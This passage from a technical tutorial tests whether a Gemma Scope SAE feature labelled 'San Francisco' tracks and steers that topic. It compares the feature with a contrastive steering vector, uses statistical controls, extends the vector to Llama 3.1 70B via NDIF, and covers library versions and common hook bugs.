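def peak(text):
    return sae.encode(read(text))[:, candidates].max(0).values

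A = torch.stack([peak(t) for t in about])      # (20, 3)
B = torch.stack([peak(t) for t in others])     # (20, 3)
wins = ((A[:, None] > B[None]).float()
        + 0.5 * (A[:, None] == B[None]).float())   # (20, 20, 3)
print(wins.mean((0, 1)))                       # one AUROC per feature
```

The last line compares each of the 20 texts about the city with each of the 20 others, 400 pairs in all, and counts ties as half. Suppose a feature always has the same value when it is on. Its AUROC then depends only on what it responds to:

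| The feature responds to | Named | Not named | Other "San" | Everything else | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city as a topic | on | on | off | off | 1.00 |
| The name "San Francisco" | on | off | off | off | 0.75 |
| Any city | on | on | on | on for 5 of 10 | 0.63 |
| The word "San" | on | off | on | off | 0.50 |

With the easy texts, all four would score 1.00.

Real features vary in strength, so results will fall between these values. With 20 texts on each side, a feature unrelated to the topic will score between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of cases, so a score of 0.63 could be chance. The four group averages are more informative. `A[:10].mean(0)` and `A[10:].mean(0)` give the first two if the lists keep the order of the table.

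The candidate with the best score goes on to the steering test. If the best score is 0.75 and the second group is near zero, the study continues with a feature for the name only. That would itself be a modest finding, because the dashboard label describes something broader.

### A vector from contrastive pairs

Gemma 2 2B is a base model, which continues text and hasn't learned to follow instructions, so telling it to act like someone who loves San Francisco is unreliable. Sentence beginnings that differ only in the city work without any instruction:

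```python
frames = ["We flew to {} last spring, and",
          "My sister found a job in {}, so"]     # write ten of these
cities = ["Chicago", "Lisbon", "Toronto", "San Diego"]

def last(text):
    return read(text)[-1]

per_frame = torch.stack([
    last(f.format("San Francisco"))
    - torch.stack([last(f.format(c)) for c in cities]).mean(0)
    for f in frames])                            # (10, 2304)
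v = per_frame.mean(0)                            # (2304,)
```

Contrasting San Francisco with four other cities keeps the vector from representing only the difference between San Francisco and one city, such as Chicago. Including San Diego reduces how much the word "San" contributes to the vector. As in the earlier recipe, both members of each pair end in the same word.

The next check takes one line of code: the cosine similarity between the vector computed from the first five frames and the vector computed from the last five. A value close to 1 means the two sets of frames give nearly the same direction. If the value is near 0.2, the vector mostly reflects the wording of particular frames, and adding frames or using a different position in the sentence would help more than changing the strength.

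#### How much of the feature is in the vector

```python
unit = sae.W_dec / sae.W_dec.norm(dim=-1, keepdim=True)   # (16384, 2304)
cos = unit @ (v / v.norm())                               # (16384,)
print(cos[candidates], cos.topk(5))
```

The largest of 16,384 random cosines would be about 0.08, while a single one is typically about 0.02. A cosine of 0.08 is therefore not interesting at the top of the full list, where chance alone would produce it, though it can be for a candidate chosen in advance.

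A feature can be part of the vector even when the cosine between them is only moderate. For example, if the vector were an equal mixture of 25 features at right angles to each other, its cosine with each would be 1/√25 = 0.2. The five strongest matches are worth looking up on Neuronpedia because they may show what else the pairs had in common, such as travel or California.

If the cosine is above about 0.9, the two directions are nearly the same and you will learn little from comparing how they steer the model. A low cosine has at least two possible explanations. The topic may be spread over many features, or the feature may be active only on the name itself, while the activations for the pairs were read a few words later. You can distinguish these explanations by printing the feature's value at each token of one frame.

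### Steering with both at the same length

The decoder direction and `v` have different lengths, so the function below rescales both and expresses the strength as a fraction of the average activation's length. With Neuronpedia's average of 149, a fraction of 0.2 adds a vector of length about 30.

```python
tok.padding_side = "left"
scale = torch.cat([read(t) for t in others]).norm(dim=-1).mean()
places = ("San Francisco", "Golden Gate", "Alcatraz", "Bay Area")

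def steer(texts, direction, share):
    push = share * scale * direction / direction.norm()
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
        h = hidden(output)
        h[:, -1] += push.to(h)
    handle = model.model.layers[12].register_forward_hook(hook)
    batch = tok(texts, return_tensors="pt", padding=True).to(device)
    torch.manual_seed(0)
    ids = model.generate(**batch, max_new_tokens=40, do_sample=True)
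    handle.remove()
    return tok.batch_decode(ids[:, batch.input_ids.shape[1]:],
                            skip_special_tokens=True)

def score(texts, direction, share):
    out = steer(texts, direction, share)
    hits = torch.tensor([any(p in t for p in places) for t in out])
    words = [t.split() for t in out]
    triples = [list(zip(w, w[1:], w[2:])) for w in words]
    variety = sum(len(set(t)) / max(len(t), 1) for t in triples)
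    return hits, variety / len(out)
```

The hook changes the last token of the prompt and then each new token as the model generates it. Padding goes on the left so the last position always holds a real token. `hits` records which texts mention the city, and `variety` is the share of three-word sequences that are distinct.

The test needs 40 openings that don't suggest any city, such as "Last weekend we decided to". Ten of them (`tuning`) are for choosing the strength, and the other thirty (`held_out`) are reserved for the final test.

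```python
feature = sae.W_dec[9435]         # the candidate with the best AUROC
for share in (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6):
    for d in (feature, v):
        hits, variety = score(tuning, d, share)
        print(share, hits.float().mean(), variety)
```

The two ends of the range test the code. At 0, the two directions must give identical text, since the hook adds nothing and the seed is the same. At 1.6, the text should be incoherent, and if it still reads normally, the hook isn't running.

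In between, the share to use for each direction is the lowest one at which the output mentions the city often without losing much variety. The two shares will probably differ, so the final test runs both directions at both shares. This compares the directions at equal length and also each at its best.

#### The controls

```python
high = 0.4                        # the larger of the two chosen shares
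random_hits = [score(held_out, random_like(v, s), high)[0].sum()
               for s in range(19)]
plain = score(held_out, v, 0)
prompted = score(["An article about San Francisco.\n\n" + t
                  for t in held_out], v, 0)
```

`random_like` is the function from the previous section. The prompt baseline is a title because a base model isn't trained to follow requests. The experiment takes 1,480 runs of the model (37 batches of 40 tokens), or about a minute at 25 runs per second.

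The share of inputs on which steering backfires, one of the earlier checks, means little here because unsteered text will hardly ever mention San Francisco, leaving steering almost no mentions to reduce. Subtracting the vectors while the model continues openings that are already about the city would test the opposite direction.

A word list is a crude measure. It misses a paragraph about cable cars on steep hills, and it counts "San Francisco San Francisco San Francisco" as a match, although `variety` should catch that. With thirty texts per condition, reading all of them for the two main directions takes a few minutes and teaches more about what steering does than any other part of the study.

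### What each result would mean

The comparison between the feature and the vector at equal length uses only the openings on which exactly one of them succeeded. If there are ten such openings and the methods are equally good, a split of 9 to 1 or more uneven would occur about 2% of the time, and a split of 8 to 2 or more uneven about 11%. So a study of this size can detect a large difference but will usually miss a small one.

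| Feature tracks the topic | Feature steers | Vector steers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Both directions carry the topic |
| yes | no | yes | The feature registers the topic in the input but does little to produce it |
| no | yes | yes or no | The feature promotes the city's name without recognising the subject |
| no | no | yes | The label is wrong, or the topic is spread over several features |
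| yes | no | no | Layer 12 may be a poor place to steer from, so try a later one |

"Steers" here means that a direction beats the unsteered model and all 19 random vectors. The second row would be no surprise, since Arad and colleagues found that most features that drive the output are in the last third of the network. Given AxBench, it also wouldn't be surprising if the title beat both directions. That would only mean that steering is the wrong tool for someone who just wants text about San Francisco, and it wouldn't change how to interpret the other rows.

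### The same vector in a 70-billion-parameter model

The contrastive part needs no SAE, so you can run it on a model for which nobody has trained one. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers at each layer. Layer 12 of Gemma is the thirteenth of 26, so the matching halfway point in Llama is layer 39, the fortieth of 80.

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

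big = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-70B")
layer = big.model.layers[39]
texts = [f.format("San Francisco") for f in frames]
texts += [f.format(c) for f in frames for c in cities]

with big.trace(texts, remote=True):
    h = layer.output[:, -1].float()                     # (50, 8192)
    w = (h[:10].mean(0) - h[10:].mean(0)).save()
    size = h.norm(dim=-1).mean().save()
```

The server does the averaging, so the download is about 33 kB. `[:, -1]` again relies on left padding, which `big.tokenizer.padding_side` confirms. The model name should exactly match an entry on NDIF's status page, and it matters whether that entry is the base or chat version.

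It makes sense to run this block on Gemma first, without `remote=True` and with layer 12 instead of 39. The result should have a cosine similarity of almost 1 with `v`, because both come from the same calculation, run through different libraries. If it doesn't, the fault is in the trace, which is much easier to debug on a small local model.

Steering happens inside `generate`:

```python
with big.generate(held_out, max_new_tokens=40,
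                  min_new_tokens=40, remote=True) as tracer:
    for step in tracer.iter[:40]:
        h = layer.output
        h[:, -1] += (0.4 * size * w / w.norm()).to(h)
    ids = tracer.result.save()

answers = big.tokenizer.batch_decode(ids[:, -40:])
```

Sending all thirty openings as one job means waiting in the queue only once. If the model stopped early, the loop could be left waiting for a token that never comes, so `min_new_tokens` prevents early stopping. The share of 0.4 is a first guess. A share carries over to a new model better than a raw length does, but it still needs a sweep on the tuning openings.

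If the vector works in both models, the effect isn't limited to the small one. If it works only in Gemma, the first thing to check is depth, and layers 30 and 50 are worth trying before drawing conclusions about scale. The feature part of the study can't be repeated on the larger model, because Goodfire's SAE on Neuronpedia is for the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B, which has different weights.

### One activation, seven names

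Many mistakes in combined projects come from two tools using different names for the same place in the model, or the same name for different places. The input of the SAE in this study has these names:

| Where | Name |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | `12-gemmascope-res-16k` |
| SAELens | `layer_12/width_16k/canonical` |
| HookedTransformer | `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` |
| TransformerBridge | `blocks.12.hook_out` |
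| PyTorch hook or NNsight | output of `model.model.layers[12]` |
| Hugging Face's `output_hidden_states` | entry 13 |
| repeng | layer 12 or −14 |

A common mistake is to choose `blocks.12.hook_in`, which is the output of layer 11 rather than layer 12. The loop over three layers at the start of the study catches this mistake.

#### The case of `output[0]`

In the usage guide's NNsight examples, SAELens reads the residual stream as `model.model.layers[12].output[0]`, which is right only when a layer returns a tuple.

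Hugging Face has been changing the layers in its transformers library to return plain tensors instead of tuples, and Llama and Qwen changed in version 4.54. According to the page for NNsight 0.8.4, a whole GPT-2 layer now returns a plain tensor, while its attention part still returns a tuple. NDIF's examples on that page use `.output` without an index for both GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, so the guide's line is out of date at least for those models. For Gemma 2, printing `type(layers[12].output)` inside a trace shows what the installed version returns. The guide's plain PyTorch examples check for a tuple, but its NNsight examples don't.

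What happens next depends on the code. With a batch of 30 prompts of n tokens each:

| The layer returns | Shape of `.output[0]` | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| A tuple | (30, n, 2304) | All prompts |
| A plain tensor | (n, 2304) | The first prompt only |

The guide's reading example stops with an error. `sae.encode` accepts the smaller tensor because its last dimension is still 2,304, but a later line tries to read three dimensions from a result that has only two.

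Steering can fail without raising an error. In a batch of 30 prompts, the line `layers[12].output[0][:] += push` adds the vector to every token of the first prompt and leaves the other 29 prompts unchanged. Even if the vector worked every time it was applied, the measured success rate would be 1 in 30, about 3%, and the researcher would conclude that steering doesn't work. Testing on a single prompt first wouldn't reveal the bug, because the line works correctly on a batch of one.

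The `hidden` function in this study handles both forms and also works inside a trace. nnterp's *NNsight Utils* documents a ready-made equivalent, `get_layer_output`, and functions that collect token activations in batches. Its examples use the older `LanguageModel` class.

#### Four quieter faults

Processed weights do little harm with Gemma but a lot with GPT-2, because centring changes GPT-2's residual stream. In the small example from the TransformerLens section, centring turned the stream (1, 3) into (−1, 1), and the cosine between the two is only 0.45. Comparing a vector from one setting with a decoder direction from the other would understate their similarity in the same way. The weights are centred if the 768 numbers of a GPT-2 activation average to zero at every token, which is quick to check.

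The start marker can inflate `scale`. Suppose a text has 12 tokens, and the marker's activation has a length of 3,000 while the other 11 each have a length of 149. The average would be (11 × 149 + 3,000) / 12 = 387, and every steering strength would be 2.6 times what the researcher intended. Some set-ups also add the marker twice, because the chat template writes it into the text and the tokenizer then puts another in front. Leaving out position 0 is then not enough, because position 1 is also a marker. Printing the first three token IDs shows whether the marker is duplicated.

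Mixing base and chat models produces no error message, since both versions of Gemma 2 2B have the same shapes. The `pt` in the release name stands for pretrained, meaning the base model. Someone who wants to steer the chat version with this SAE can run the three-layer check on that version to see how much the error grows.

Precision is the least serious of the four. In bfloat16, the two-byte format used here, numbers between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart. A typical coordinate of this layer is about 3, and a steering vector of length 15 changes it by about 0.3, so the rounding error is at most 2.5% of the change. In the rare coordinates near 300, representable numbers are 2 apart, so adding 0.3 has no effect. Loading the model in float32 removes the problem but uses 5.2 GB more memory. The older two-byte format, float16, is a worse choice because it can't represent numbers above 65,504.

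### Versions that install together

According to DepScope, SAELens depends on TransformerLens and Hugging Face's transformers library, and TransformerLens also depends on transformers. All three change quickly. Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 5.0.0* announced that minor versions would come out every week instead of every five weeks. Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) list version 5.22.2 on 6 November, so the actual pace has been closer to one minor version every two weeks.

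| Package | A recent version | Date | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnsight | 0.8.4 | 23 November 2026 | Ready-built for 3.10 to 3.14 |
| transformers | 5.22.2 | 6 November 2026 | 3.10 or later, as of 5.9.0 |
| sae-lens | 6.43.0 | By 1 May 2026 | |
| transformer-lens | 3.1.0 | By 30 April 2026 | |

The Python requirement for transformers comes from Hugging Face's *transformers 5.9.0* (2026). The four rows are not a recipe. A SAELens release from the spring may rule out a transformers release from the autumn, and pinning all four by hand invites a conflict. The reliable way to get a set that every package's requirements allow is to name only the two packages the study imports for their own sake and let pip work out the rest:

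```
python3.12 -m venv study
source study/bin/activate
pip install "nnsight==0.8.4" "sae-lens>=6.43"
pip check
pip freeze > versions.txt
```

Both packages must be installed in one command so that pip resolves their requirements together. Without the lower bound on SAELens, pip may resolve a conflict by silently installing a release from before version 6, which uses the old loading call. `pip check` reports any requirements that are still broken, and `versions.txt` lists the package versions to publish with the results.

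If pip can't resolve the dependencies, two separate environments will work, because the NDIF step doesn't use the SAE and shares only the lists of texts with the local part.

### Moving to Gemma 3

With Gemma 3 and Gemma Scope 2, the study can use a chat model with SAEs trained for it. The loading code follows the example that SAELens gives:

```python
from sae_lens.analysis.sae_transformer_bridge import SAETransformerBridge

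model = SAETransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    "google/gemma-3-4b-it", device="cuda")
sae_id = "layer_17_width_16k_l0_medium"
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    "gemma-scope-2-4b-it-res", sae_id, device="cuda")
```

Layer 17 of 34 is again the middle of the model. The openings become ordinary requests in the chat format, the title becomes an instruction, and the contrastive pairs can use persona prompts. Feature numbers don't carry over, so the search on Neuronpedia has to be repeated, and the layer check needs new expected values. Plain hooks still work, but the 4-billion-parameter model and the larger ones also take images, so their language layers are nested deeper in the model object. `print(model)` shows the path to them, and `sae.cfg.d_in` gives the required activation width.

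### Tutorials to continue with

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, publishes its course material free online. Its interpretability chapter starts with writing a transformer from scratch and goes on to exercises with TransformerLens, SAEs and NNsight. It is the longest of the options here, and the best for someone who could follow the code above but not change it.

For a shorter next step, SAELens has notebooks that run in Google Colab. The one on loading and analysing pretrained SAEs is closest to this study. Another applies the logit lens to features, which would help explain a feature that detects a concept but doesn't steer the model's output. Two more train and test SAEs on synthetic data, where the true features are known and errors are therefore visible. NDIF links to a starter notebook, which covers the API key, loading a remote model and changing its activations,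 and to a longer walkthrough of NNsight. For more theory, the Bau Lab's course pages at Northeastern introduce the residual stream and the logit lens with worked examples.

Much of this material, and much of the code that AI coding assistants learned from, is older than the current releases. Signs of older code are `LanguageModel`, `.output[0]` and three return values from `SAE.from_pretrained`. NDIF offers plug-ins that give Claude Code and OpenAI Codex up-to-date instructions for NDIF's own library.
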